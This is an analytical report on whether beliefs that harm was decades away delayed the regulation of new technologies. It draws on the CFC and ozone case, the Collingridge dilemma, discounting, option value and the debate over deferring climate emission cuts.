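# Did the Belief That Harm Was Far Off Delay the Regulation of New Technologies? Evidence from Past Cases

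## How could a belief about timing delay regulation, and how would we know?

Governments have often regulated new technologies late, after millions of people were already using them. Scholars attribute the delay to industry lobbying, scientific disagreement and slow legislatures. Another explanation is that the people who could have acted believed the harm was decades away, and waited because they thought they had time.

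DuPont, the American chemical company whose Freon division sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), stated that reasoning clearly. CFCs are synthetic gases that were used in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. In 1974 two American scientists proposed that the gases rise into the stratosphere and break down there, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and could cause more skin cancer. US agencies soon began to phase out CFCs in spray cans, then their largest use. In 1986 DuPont explained why it had wanted further rules to wait. The theory implied that ozone loss would come gradually over a long period, and the company had expected scientists to settle the open questions fairly quickly. It had therefore reasoned that "there was time to develop the needed scientific understanding" before any harm occurred.

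How a government should handle the next technology depends partly on whether past rules came late because people believed harm was far off, or would have come late anyway. Better forecasting can shorten a delay caused by a bad forecast, but it does little about one caused by lobbying or a gap in the law.

### Forecasts, lags and rules made in advance

An arrival forecast is an estimate of when a technology, or a harm from it, will appear. It does not have to include a date. For example, DuPont's phrase "only gradually over a long period" is a vague arrival forecast.

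Governance lag is the time between wide use of a technology, or a credible warning about it, and binding rules that address the harm. Measuring the lag from wide use makes regulators look slower than measuring it from the warning. CFCs, for example, were in use for decades before the first warning in 1974. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001) measures the lag from the first credible warning in 14 case histories, including asbestos, mad cow disease and the collapse of fisheries. Effective action took years or decades to follow in many of these cases, and more than a century in some.

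Anticipatory governance here means rules or institutions that exist before a technology goes into use, or before anyone has seen its harm. Many writers use the term more loosely. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), an article on the early years of nanotechnology policy in the United States, defines it as a capacity, spread through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". In its *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asks governments to move from managing risks to "getting ahead" of technology, by means that range from scanning for early signs of change to trial regulations under supervision. This report keeps to the narrower sense because a foresight unit that publishes scenarios would meet the looser definitions but would not shorten a governance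 lag unless somebody turned its work into a rule.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

Two familiar accounts of late regulation resemble the timing explanation, and people often run them together with it.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, set out the Collingridge dilemma in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society could still change it easily but does not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why. A young technology is still changing, and its effects become visible only after firms have built it into products and sold them widely, and people have arranged their lives around them. By then, some groups have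 an interest in keeping the technology.

Regulators can fall into Collingridge's dilemma without ever considering when the harm will arrive, because ignorance at the start and entrenched interests at the end are enough. His remedies did not depend on forecasts either. Genus and Stirling complain that writers constantly cite the dilemma but read little further, and so miss his practical proposals for keeping technology under control. For example, he advised societies to keep several technical options open, and he thought a system of many small units was easier to change than one with a few very large and expensive units.

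The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law can follow. Legislatures deadlock, agencies take years to write a rule, and courts take years to interpret it, by which time the product has changed. This kind of delay, too, can occur without a belief that harm is far off. A parliament could expect harm next year, start work at once and still finish too late.

A case from Ahern's *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* (2025) shows how these accounts can combine. Before 2017, authorities around the world regarded distributed ledgers, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies, as too immature to regulate in financial markets. A rush of initial coin offerings followed, in which start-ups sold new digital tokens to the public. The European Union adopted its regulation on crypto-assets in 2023. Slow lawmaking may account for much of the time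 after 2017. The earlier inaction looks more like a judgement that it was too early to regulate, although "immature" could equally have meant that officials did not know what they would be regulating.

The timing explanation makes a narrower claim than the Collingridge dilemma or the pacing problem. It is that someone with the power to act had a forecast of when the harm would arrive, and that the forecast changed what they did. The archives should differ depending on which explanation is right. If the Collingridge dilemma explains the delay, the early files will contain little about the harm. If the pacing problem explains it, they will contain bills and draft rules that came too late. The timing explanation needs evidence of both an estimate of when the harm would arrive and a decision to wait because of that estimate.

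### Four beliefs that people confuse

Officials who decline to act on a warning may hold different beliefs, and a brief statement that there is "no immediate danger" fits more than one of them. Asking what news would have changed an official's mind can help distinguish these beliefs.

- The harm is far off. The official expects damage, but not for decades, and should reconsider if the estimate shortens.
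- The harm is small. The date is beside the point; a larger estimate of the damage should matter.
- The harm is uncertain. The official does not know whether the warning is true and is waiting for evidence.
- Nobody has thought of the harm. There is no belief to revise until someone makes a discovery.

A table in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) distinguishes risk, where people know the possible effects and their probabilities, from uncertainty, where they know the effects but not the probabilities, and ignorance, where they do not know the effects. It classifies asbestos as a risk since 1965, antibiotics in animal feed as a case of uncertainty since 1969, and CFCs before 1974 as a case of ignorance. Since the effects of CFCs were unknown before 1974, a belief about when harm would arrive cannot explain why governments did not regulate them until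 then. The table does not classify harms by when they are expected, and a harm with known effects could be months or decades away, whether or not its probability is known.

The European Environment Agency also distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. Ignorance is "societal" when nobody has the relevant knowledge and "institutional" when somebody has it but the decision-makers do not. The difference affects whose beliefs count, because a scientist's forecast cannot have persuaded a minister to wait if it never reached the minister.

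In practice, people mix these beliefs or shift from one to another. After British vets identified mad cow disease in 1986, the government kept reassuring the public that it had no evidence of particular dangers, while the research that could have found such evidence started years later or not at all. The government had come to treat an uncertain harm as a small one, although nobody had learned anything new about it. Within a page, DuPont's statement says that ozone loss would be slow, that large uncertainties remained, and that measurements over twenty years showed no persistent change in the ozone layer, so a reader could quote it to support three different explanations of the delay.

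People may also hold a belief about timing that they rarely write down. The European Environment Agency suspects that many authorities assumed any serious problem would show itself "in good time for corrective action". This is a belief about when the warning would come rather than when the harm would, and it may well have been common. But the agency qualifies the claim with "presumably" because it is inferring the belief from what officials failed to monitor, which is weaker evidence than a document in which an official states it.

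### Rival causes of delay

Even a sincere belief that harm was distant may have made no difference, because something else would have delayed regulation anyway. Five other possible causes of delay come up repeatedly.

The simplest alternative explanation for delay is cost. Controls impose expenses now on identifiable firms and customers, while the benefits arrive later and are spread thinly. A government may judge controls too expensive regardless of when it expects the harm.

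Regulation costs more when substitutes are lacking. DuPont reported that it had found alternatives for some uses of CFCs but not all, and that bringing them to market in volume would take about five years. It also said that no one had a market or regulatory reason to start. The shortage of substitutes was therefore partly a result of the lack of regulation as well as a cause of it, and it can be hard to say which came first.

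Organised industry has the motive and the means to resist regulation. In *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?* (2013), Le Menestrel and Rode reviewed research and case studies on firms that disregarded signs of danger in their own products, and found that the firms often did so for economic reasons. Parson lists the arguments that opponents of controls tend to use, none of which is about time: the activity is too small to matter or too valuable to restrict, critics have singled it out unfairly, no acceptable alternative exists, or no control would work.

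The law can block action that officials want to take. An agency may lack authority over a newly discovered kind of harm, or a statute may protect a company from lawsuits. Politicians who object to regulation on principle will oppose it as firmly for a harm expected next year as for one expected in 2060.

These causes don't necessarily rule out the timing explanation, and some of them can work through it. An industry that wants delay may itself supply the forecast that harm is far off, in which case lobbying causes the delay by means of the forecast. A government focused on the next election may ignore any harm more than a few years away, so that even an accurate forecast of harm in ten years leads to inaction. In that case a forecast of eight years would have made no difference, because the government's short horizon caused the delay.

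### The four tests

Four questions help to separate a belief that delayed regulation from one that merely accompanied the delay.

| Test | Evidence for the timing explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Did decision-makers believe the harm was distant? | A dated memo, hearing or report in which people with power to act give or accept a long estimate | Only outsiders made the estimate, or officials expected harm soon, or nobody made an estimate |
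| Did they give this as a reason to wait? | A document from the time that links the distance of the harm to the decision | Officials mention the distance but justify waiting by cost, doubt or lack of authority |
| Did policy move when the estimate shortened? | Officials reopen the question soon after a shorter estimate reaches them | The estimate shortens and nothing happens, or policy moves while the estimate stays put |
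| Can rival causes explain the delay? | Delay persists even where substitutes were cheap, industry was weak and the law allowed action | Uses or countries with the same forecast got different rules, and cost or lobbying accounts for the difference |

Political scientists who trace causes within a single case distinguish evidence that a hypothesis needs from evidence that supports it. *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* describes a "hoop" test, which eliminates a hypothesis that fails but lends little support to one that passes. Whether decision-makers believed the harm was distant is a hoop test. A memo containing the words "we can wait because this is decades away" is closer to a "smoking gun" in the same scheme. It strongly supports the explanation but does not rule out others, since people often give a respectable reason in place of the real one. "Doubly decisive" evidence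 would confirm one explanation and eliminate the rest, but BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, warns that evaluators rarely have it, so most verdicts on historical cases will be matters of degree.

When a government changes policy after an estimate of the time until harm is shortened, the new estimate may not be the reason, because the event that shortened it often settles other doubts too. If researchers find that damage has already begun, they show both that the harm is near and that it is real, and a government that then acts may be responding to either fact. The easiest cases to interpret are those in which only the expected date changed.

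Documents from the time are better evidence than later recollections. When DuPont described its earlier reasoning in 1986, it was also calling for producers to be included in the American rule-making, and it had good reason to present its past conduct as sensible. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981) is better evidence of the industry's thinking, because it argued during the dispute that ozone monitoring "allows regulatory decisions to be delayed". Private papers are the best evidence of what people believed, which may differ from the reasons they gave in public.

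The tests give a mixed result when applied to DuPont's own account. The company gave the slowness of the harm as a reason to wait. Yet in 1986 it supported worldwide limits on emissions while still citing models that predicted no significant change in total ozone for at least several decades. Its forecast of when harm would arrive had not shortened, but CFC production was growing again and the company now expected the science to take many more years. The timing explanation also fits poorly with the treatment of spray cans. Slow ozone loss was as good an argument for leaving spray cans alone as for leaving refrigerators alone, but American regulators acted on the spray cans in the 1970s. The forecast cannot explain that difference, though the availability of substitutes might.

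### The selection problem

The cases that people remember are a poor sample. A technology that caused a disaster after years of inaction attracts historians, lawsuits and official inquiries, all of which produce documents. An early rule that worked leaves no disaster to investigate, and neither does a decision to wait that turned out to be harmless.

The best-known collections of cases have this bias. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) says that it and its predecessor consist mostly of "false negatives", cases where early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. For the 2013 volume, the editors chose topics with help from advisers, including members of a scientific society for occupational and environmental health. Choosing cases this way is sensible for gathering lessons about delay, but it cannot show how often delay occurs or what usually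 precedes it.

Suppose officials are told that the harms of twenty technologies are decades away, and they promptly regulate fifteen of them anyway. Of the five they leave alone, three turn out to be dangerous. A historian who starts from the disasters finds three cases, each with a distant forecast and a long wait, and may well conclude that distant forecasts cause delay. Yet officials acted promptly in fifteen of the twenty cases with distant forecasts. Even that figure would mean little without comparing it with the figure for technologies whose harms officials expected soon.

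Adding successes to the sample helps. Parson's classification of risks, for example, includes civil aviation, where fatal accidents have declined for decades. But successes can be hard to interpret. When a government restricts something early and no harm follows, the rule may have prevented the harm, or the warning may have been a false alarm, meaning it was unfounded. Parson adds that, for the most extreme risks, people may have taken a dangerous step and been lucky.

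## When is it reasonable to wait if harm is decades away?

DuPont's reasoning that slow ozone loss left time for research on CFCs was not foolish on its face. A government that hears of a harm fifty years away has other uses for its money and will probably know more in ten years. So even if a distant forecast did delay a rule, the delay may have been a good decision. Economists have studied when waiting makes sense since at least the 1970s, first for the development of wild land and later for climate change.

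### Discounting

Economists give a future loss less weight than the same loss today, and the discount rate is the annual percentage by which that weight shrinks. At 3% a year, $100 of harm in 50 years counts as about $23 today. At 5% it counts as about $9, and at 7% about $3, so a government using 7% would not spend $4 now to prevent it.

| Discount rate | Harm of 100 in 20 years | In 50 years | In 100 years |
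|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 76 | 50 | 25 |
| 3% | 55 | 23 | 5 |
| 5% | 38 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 7% | 26 | 3 | 0.1 |

Discounting also makes it cheaper to act later. At a 5% annual return, a government that must spend 10 twenty years from now can cover that by investing just under 4 today. If acting then would prevent as much damage as acting now, the government should wait.

Economists disagree sharply about the discount rate. Many calculate it with the Ramsey formula, r = ρ + η × g, where ρ is how much less we value well-being merely because it comes later, η is how much less an extra dollar matters to someone richer, and g is the growth rate of the economy. The Stern Review, written for the British government in 2006, set ρ close to zero and arrived at a rate of 1.4%. The economist William Nordhaus used 5.5% and traced most of his disagreement with Stern to the choice of rate, as the Cato Institute's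 *How Should We Value the Future* recounts. Those who take the rate from financial markets argue that money invested elsewhere might leave our descendants better off than money spent on prevention. Their critics reply that nobody can safely invest money for people a century from now, and that being born later does not make a person matter less.

Governments also disagree about the discount rate. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, uses 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% up to year 75 and 2.5% after that, so harm of 100 in 50 years is worth about 20 today. American agencies used 3% and 7% until 2023, when the Biden administration moved to 2%. President Trump ordered a return to the older guidance in 2025. At 2%, the same harm is worth about 37. Experts widely support the 2% rate, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. But *What OIRA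 Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) found that most of the government's nine reviewers thought the change to 2% unwise.

Discounting reduces the present value of a distant harm, so an official who says that a harm is too small to justify a rule may be relying on how far off it is without saying so. One way to check is to see what the official did when the estimated date moved closer. At the 5% rate in the table, the harm is worth 9 if it is 50 years off and 38 if it is 20 years off, so an official who was really discounting should have reopened the question when the estimate fell from 50 years to 20.

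### The option value of waiting

Waiting also has an option value, which is what a decision-maker gains by putting off a costly decision until more is known. Pindyck (1990) pointed out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that with most business investments, the firm cannot recover its money but can delay spending it. Regulation that makes factories scrap working equipment can also be delayed, and nobody can recover its cost if the warning turns out to be false.

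Suppose that acting now costs 10 and prevents the harm entirely. If the government waits, there is a 70% chance that the harm proves mild and the government pays nothing. There is a 30% chance that it proves severe. The government must then pay the 10 after all, and society also suffers some irreversible damage, H, that early action would have prevented. The expected cost of waiting is

0.3 × (10 + H) = 3 + 0.3H.

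If there is no irreversible damage, waiting costs 3 on average and acting costs 10, so waiting is clearly better. With irreversible damage of H, waiting costs 3 + 0.3H on average, which is less than 10 as long as H is below about 23. Acting is therefore better if the damage would be more than about 2.3 times the cost of acting, even though the harm will probably be mild.

The threshold depends heavily on the chance of severe harm. If that chance is 10%, waiting is better until H reaches 90, but if it is 50%, waiting is better only until H reaches 10. The threshold also depends on when the harm would occur. If the irreversible damage would occur in twenty years, a government that discounts at 5% should tolerate up to about 78. A forecast that harm is far off can therefore justify waiting when the same odds and damage would call for action if the harm were expected soon.

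The economists who introduced option value argued for caution about development, not for delay in regulation. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and separate work by the French economist Claude Henry in the same year both treated development as the irreversible step. Suppose that developing a valley will prove to be worth either 20 more or 20 less than preserving it, with equal odds, and that its owner will learn which in ten years. An owner who has to make a permanent choice today expects to gain nothing by developing. An owner who preserves the valley for now can wait and develop it only if that proves to be worth more. This gives an expected gain of 10, which is the option value of preservation.

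Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general expression as

E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]),

where B₀ and B₁ are the later benefits of preserving and developing, and E means the average over what might happen. The result is never negative, because someone who chooses after seeing the facts does at least as well on average as someone who chooses before. Fisher also showed that this is the same quantity as the value of a firm's option to postpone an investment.

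Option value can therefore support either regulating or waiting. The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that both the benefits at stake and the costs of a policy may be irreversible. A company facing a ban will point to the factories it would have to write off, while its critics can reply that nobody can remove a gas that has already reached the stratosphere. The choice depends on which loss is larger and harder to undo, and regulating at least has the advantage that a government can later repeal the rule.

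Fisher adds that postponement has option value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and is still free to act on it, a condition that people who recommend waiting often neglect. Because the British government was slow to start research on mad cow disease, it took the risks of waiting and got little of the benefit.

### Lead time

A government can wait safely only while the harm is further away than the lead time, which is the time between deciding to act and seeing the harm decrease. Lead time includes passing the law, replacing equipment and waiting for nature or society to recover. If the government waits past that point, it will be too late to prevent the harm, and neither discounting nor option value will help.

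In a hypothetical case, scientists expect a harm in 40 years. The legislature needs 8 years to pass a law, industry needs 15 to replace its equipment, and the environment needs 20 to recover. The lead time is 8 + 15 + 20 = 43 years, so action is already three years late. An official who looks only at the forecast will think there are decades to spare. Waiting ten years for more research would leave enough time only if the harm were at least 53 years away.

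Replacing equipment can take longer than its working life suggests. *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement* (Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade, 1997) gives lifetimes of 10 to 40 years for appliances, cars, power stations and refineries. It also cites evidence that new energy sources, without policies to help them, had taken about 50 years to grow from 1% to 50% of their potential. Mines, ports, pipelines and power stations depend on one another, so it is hard to replace one while the rest stay in place. Buildings and roads last even longer. According to the paper, decisions from the decade after the Second World War were still influencing emissions in the 1990s.

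Before it decides to regulate, a government can shorten the lead time. If research cuts the time needed to replace equipment from 15 years to 5, the lead time in the example falls to 33 years, and the government has seven years to spare instead of being three years late. Giving an agency legal authority in advance could also shorten the lead time.

A memo that puts the harm 40 years away is evidence of what officials believed, but not that they had good reason to wait. To justify waiting, they also needed an estimate of how long a response would take or how much damage a delay would add. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the added damage from a two-year delay in acting on CFCs in 1976.

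### When the arrival date is uncertain

Forecasters rarely know when a harm will arrive, and an official who plans for the middle of the range may start too late. Suppose that a harm will arrive in 20, 40 or 60 years, with equal odds, and that the lead time is 20 years. The average arrival is 40 years away, so an official who plans for the average will start in 20 years. If the harm arrives in 20 years, that start is 20 years too late. Starting today avoids this risk, but it is 20 years too early if the harm arrives in 40 years and 40 years too early if it arrives in 60.

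If each premature year counts as a loss of 1 and each late year as a loss of c, the average loss is (0 + 20 + 40) / 3 = 20 from starting today and (20c + 0 + 20) / 3 from starting in 20 years. Starting today is better whenever c is greater than 2. If a late year is ten times as bad as a premature one, the average loss from waiting is about 73, although there is only a one-in-three chance that waiting causes any lateness. The early end of the range matters most to the decision because being wrong there causes the largest losses.

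Ha-Duong and colleagues found a similar effect in a model of carbon dioxide emissions. They assumed that the world would have to keep the gas's concentration below 450, 550 or 650 parts per million, each equally likely, and that nobody would know which limit applied until 2020. If emissions kept growing, the concentration would pass the lowest limit around 2030, the middle one around 2065 and the highest at the end of the century or later.

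In one version of the model, with a slow-changing energy system and a 3% discount rate, the cheapest plan for a known ceiling of 550 cut emissions in 2020 by 7% from their expected level. When 550 was only the average of the three possible ceilings, the best cut doubled to 14%. It rose to 21% if the ceiling would not be known until 2035, close to the 24% needed for a known ceiling of 450. A longer wait for information called for larger early cuts because the lowest ceiling might otherwise become too expensive to meet.

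The effect was weaker in models that weigh costs against benefits, which allow a government to miss a target and accept some extra damage. Ha-Duong and colleagues required the world to meet the ceiling whatever it cost. *Decision Analytical Frameworks*, published in 2001 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, compared the two kinds of model. The best policy in the cost-benefit models included only modest extra cuts in the first two decades, even as insurance against an unlikely catastrophe. So the case for planning around the earliest date is strongest when crossing the threshold would be intolerable, and weaker when the damage grows gradually.

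### The argument over deferring emission cuts

Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996) made the best-known case for waiting on climate change in *Economic and environmental choices in the stabilization of atmospheric CO2 concentrations*. They accepted the goal of stabilising carbon dioxide, and their argument was about when to cut emissions. A given ceiling on carbon dioxide concentrations allows a roughly fixed total of emissions, so the world can either begin cutting at once or emit more early and cut steeply later. Janssen and de Vries (2000), in *Climate change policy targets and the role of technological change*, summarise the conclusion that putting off cuts for many years would be cheaper and would still allow the world to meet ceilings above 450 parts per million.

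In *Stabilization of Atmospheric Greenhouse Gases* (1997), the IPCC set out the reasons for delaying cuts in emissions. Power stations and other equipment last for decades, and owners lose money if they scrap them early. Alternatives to fossil fuels should become cheaper, and discounting lowers the present cost of later cuts. Delaying cuts also allowed more emissions in total. With a ceiling of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the path with later cuts allowed about 990 billion tonnes of carbon between 1991 and 2100, compared with 870 billion on an earlier IPCC path to the same ceiling.

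The IPCC reported in 2001 that when several groups of modellers compared the two paths, the one with slower early cuts cost less. But the modellers assumed that everyone knew the right ceiling, and they left out any difference in climate damage between the paths. Wigley and colleagues had themselves calculated that the choice of path could change temperature by up to 0.2°C, and sea level by up to 4 centimetres, by 2100.

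The deferred path still required immediate action. The IPCC insisted in 1997 that it was not a "do nothing" or "wait and see" strategy. New equipment would have to emit less than it otherwise would, governments would have to pay for research straight away, and in the models, everyone immediately adopted any measure that cost nothing overall. A government that skipped these steps could not cite the models as evidence that deferral would cost less.

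In *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare*, Lempert and Hammitt (1993) thought institutional reform, technical aid to poorer countries and research on low-emission technology mattered more in the near term than targets for cutting emissions. These measures would make large cuts possible later if they proved necessary. The economist Thomas Schelling had also put research first in a 1980 letter on carbon dioxide, but Lempert and Hammitt wanted governments to shorten the lead time for large cuts as well as learn more about the danger.

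Whether a moderate start on cutting emissions was cheaper than an aggressive one depended on the temperature limit and on how sensitive the climate was. *A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change* (Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger, 1992) compared a moderate policy of energy conservation alone with an aggressive one that also switched fuels. Each policy ran from 1992 to 2002, followed by the cheapest route to a chosen temperature limit. If a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 2.5°C, the moderate start was cheaper for any limit above 2.1°C, and the aggressive start was cheaper for anything stricter. If a doubling would cause 4.5°C of warming, that threshold rose to 2.9°C. Governments in 1992 did not know how sensitive the climate was or what limit they would choose. For the limit they adopted in Paris in 2015, well below 2°C, the aggressive start was cheaper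 in both cases by these estimates.

Critics of deferral mainly argued that although waiting avoids scrapping existing power stations early, it also lets companies build new ones. The IPCC warned in 1997 that after a couple of decades of delay, meeting a limit below 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide might require society to replace much of what it had built in the meantime.

Ha-Duong and colleagues estimated the cost of waiting. They thought the energy system would realistically take 40 to 60 years to change, rather than the 20 or so assumed in existing models. With a CO2 ceiling of 450 ppm and a 3% discount rate, waiting from 1997 to 2020 raised the total cost by 25% if the system took 20 years to change, and by 70% if it took 50. With a ceiling of 550 ppm, the increases were only 3% and 10%. Raising the discount rate to 5% made little difference to most of these figures. Delay was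 cheap only when the deadline was much further away than the time the system needed to change.

The other main reply was about why technology gets cheaper. If research lowers the price, a government can pay for research first and cut emissions later for less money. But if the price drops through learning by doing, as firms gain experience making and using the technology, a government that waits may keep the price high. Waiting for CFC substitutes before regulating CFCs raised the same problem.

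Economists disagreed about how much this weakened the case for waiting. Research by Goulder and Mathai, which the IPCC's *Critical Factors Affecting the Timing of Emissions Reductions* discussed in 2001, found that learning by doing has two opposing effects. It makes early cuts more valuable because they build experience, but it also makes later cuts cheaper, which is a reason to postpone them. Ha-Duong and colleagues expected that learning by doing, combined with slow-changing equipment, would call for even larger early cuts. Schwoon and Tol examined this combination and found that slow-changing equipment made the overall effect more ambiguous. The argument about equipment is therefore the stronger of the two replies, at least where the deadline is close.

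Deferral also depends on future governments, because the cheapest path in these models assumes that they will make the steep cuts left to them. In *Short-Term Decisions Under Long-Term Uncertainty*, Tol (1997) allowed for the chance that later policymakers would be less ambitious. He found that a government that wants to limit total emissions over a long period should then cut more now.

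## Did forecasts of slow ozone loss delay limits on CFCs?

CFCs are a better test than most technologies of whether forecasts of distant harm delay regulation, because governments on both sides of the Atlantic read much the same forecasts and made very different decisions. From 1975, scientists published estimates of how much ozone CFCs would destroy and how fast. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, although its scientific advisers had said that a two-year delay would do very little harm. The European Community settled for a 30% cut in the use of CFCs in spray cans. The United States then shelved a plan to limit CFCs in refrigerators, foams and solvents. Officials had a forecast of slow ozone loss each time, so the forecast alone cannot explain why they acted in one case and waited in another.

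### What CFCs were for and how they destroy ozone

Researchers at General Motors invented CFCs in the early 1930s as a safer alternative to existing refrigerants. Ethylene was flammable, sulphur dioxide was poisonous and corrosive, and ammonia was all three. After the Second World War, government researchers found that pressurised refrigerants dispersed insecticide in a fine, effective spray. A mixture of CFC-11 and CFC-12 became the standard propellant for spray cans after low-pressure valves were developed in the 1950s, according to Hoffmann and Klauder's *Fluorocarbons*, the environmental impact statement that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) completed in 1978. Manufacturers also used CFCs as solvents and to blow bubbles into foam plastics. In the 1960s and 1970s, more than two-thirds of the world's CFC output went into spray cans for products such as deodorant and shaving cream,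 according to the preface to Rowland and Molina's *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle* (2001).

CFCs are safe to handle because they hardly react with anything, but this also lets them survive long enough to reach the stratosphere. The chlorine atoms that ultraviolet light frees there destroy ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step frees the chlorine atom to react with another ozone molecule. Each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules, according to a *Resources* magazine article on the dispute. The cycle pauses when chlorine combines with other substances to form compounds such as hydrogen chloride, and it ends when air currents carry those compounds out of the stratosphere. A forecaster therefore has to know the speed of many side reactions as well as the two main ones.

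Most forecasts gave the steady-state depletion, which is the percentage of ozone that would eventually be missing if factories released the same amount of CFCs every year. The gases would build up until sunlight destroyed as much each year as the factories released. Their concentration would then stop rising, and the ozone loss would level off. This percentage gives the size of the harm but not its date, although readers could easily take it for a prediction about the near future. In 1976 scientists thought the loss would take roughly 50 years to reach half that level.

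Recovery would be slow too. Even if all releases stopped, CFCs already in the lower atmosphere would keep moving upward. Hoffmann and Klauder reported that the ozone loss would grow for about another decade, to about 1.5 times its level when releases ended, and then take 50 to 75 years to fall back to that earlier level. If governments waited for a 2% loss before banning every use worldwide, the loss would reach 3% about ten years later and return to 2% 60 to 85 years after the ban.

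### The Academy's forecasts

The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, issued four forecasts of ozone loss in eight years. Its research arm, the National Research Council, published the first in *Halocarbons, Environmental Effects of Chlorofluoromethane Release* (1976). All four assumed that CFC releases would stay at about their mid-1970s level.

| Report | Eventual ozone loss | Range of uncertainty | How soon |
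|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% | 2 to 20% | About 3.5% after 50 years |
| 1979 | 16.5% | 5 to 28% | Half within 30 years |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% | – | Steady state only |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% | – | Steady state only |

Some accounts give the 1976 figure as 7.5%, which is the calculated value before rounding. Accounts differ more on an earlier estimate by Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, the chemists who proposed the theory in 1974. *Resources* reported that they expected a loss of 7 to 13% in 15 years, but other accounts give the same numbers over a much longer period. The 7 to 13% was more likely an eventual loss than a 15-year one. The Academy's forecast used the same chemistry and reached a similar eventual loss, but with ozone falling by only about 0.1% a year at first.

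The forecasts changed mainly because chemists remeasured reactions in the laboratory. In 1977 a new measurement showed that one reaction between nitrogen and hydrogen compounds was nearly 30 times faster than modellers had assumed. NASA raised its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from 5–9% in March of that year to 10.8–16.5% by September. After 1979, revisions to five other processes lowered the estimates again. In *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, an appendix to the Academy's 1982 report, Cicerone put the eventual loss at perhaps 6%. He expected the estimates to keep rising and falling, and noted that the models had not changed in concept since before anyone suspected CFCs of depleting ozone.

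*New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that between 1976 and 1979 the forecast eventual ozone loss more than doubled, and the time needed to reach half of it fell from about 50 years to 30. The time needed to reach a fixed level of damage fell further. A 3.5% loss was about 50 years away in the 1976 forecast, but only about 13 years away in the 1979 forecast if that forecast's loss built up evenly over the first 30 years.

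The later reports are harder to read as forecasts of timing because their best-known figures are all for steady-state ozone loss. A lower steady-state loss implies that a given loss will come later or never. On the 1984 figures, ozone loss would never reach 5% unless releases grew. An official who became less worried in 1984 could have been responding to a smaller harm or a more distant one, and we cannot determine which from the Academy's figures.

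### The spray-can ban

American regulators first refused to act because they doubted the theory. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban CFC spray cans in November 1974 and sent a similar petition to the FDA in July 1975. Both agencies refused. The FDA wanted to see the Academy's study first, and the commission said it had too little information to judge whether the theory was correct. Neither of the reasons that Hoffmann and Klauder quote concerns how long the harm would take to arrive.

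A federal task force had already taken a firmer position in June 1975. It expected an ozone loss of about 7% at most, after several decades, but still concluded that the government would have to restrict CFCs unless new evidence removed the concern. Officials used the time before the expected loss to prepare a rule. If the Academy agreed, the restrictions could take effect by January 1978, leaving time for more research and for companies to adjust.

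In September 1976, the Academy's committee reported that some regulation was "almost certain to be necessary at some time", but it saw no imminent danger and advised the government to put off the decision for a year or two. The committee had compared halving CFC releases in 1977 with halving them in 1979. According to *Resources*, the delay would change the ozone loss at any later date by no more than one-sixth of 1%, and more than a century later it might cause fewer than five extra deaths a year. Measurements already under way were likely to reduce the uncertainty considerably in the meantime, which gave the committee a further reason to wait.

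The agencies decided within a month not to wait. On 12 October Russell Train, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), announced that the United States would begin phasing out nonessential uses of CFCs, and the FDA declared the same intention that day. Hoffmann and Klauder write that the agencies agreed more research would help, but saw an unreasonable long-term risk and a "negligible benefit" from products that mainly offered convenience. Hoffmann and Klauder also treated the slowness of ozone loss as a reason to act, since people might not feel the effects for many years, but the damage would then last for many more, even after the most drastic measures.

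The agencies still got much of the benefit of waiting, because a federal rule takes time to write. The task force had recommended starting at once for this reason and described that course as "not inconsistent" with the Academy's advice. The agencies issued the final rules in March 1978, eighteen months after the Academy's report. By then, new results had strengthened the case for a ban, including NASA's higher estimate of September 1977. If the agencies had waited two years before drafting the rules, the ban might not have come until 1980.

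Two agencies issued the US ban on CFC propellants under different laws, though histories often credit it to the EPA alone or to the United States in general. The FDA banned the propellants in food, drugs, cosmetics and medical devices, which covered the hair sprays, deodorants and antiperspirants that used most of the gas. The EPA banned them in other products under the new Toxic Substances Control Act. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had started its own proceedings in November 1976, but said it would drop them to the extent that the EPA's action made them unnecessary.

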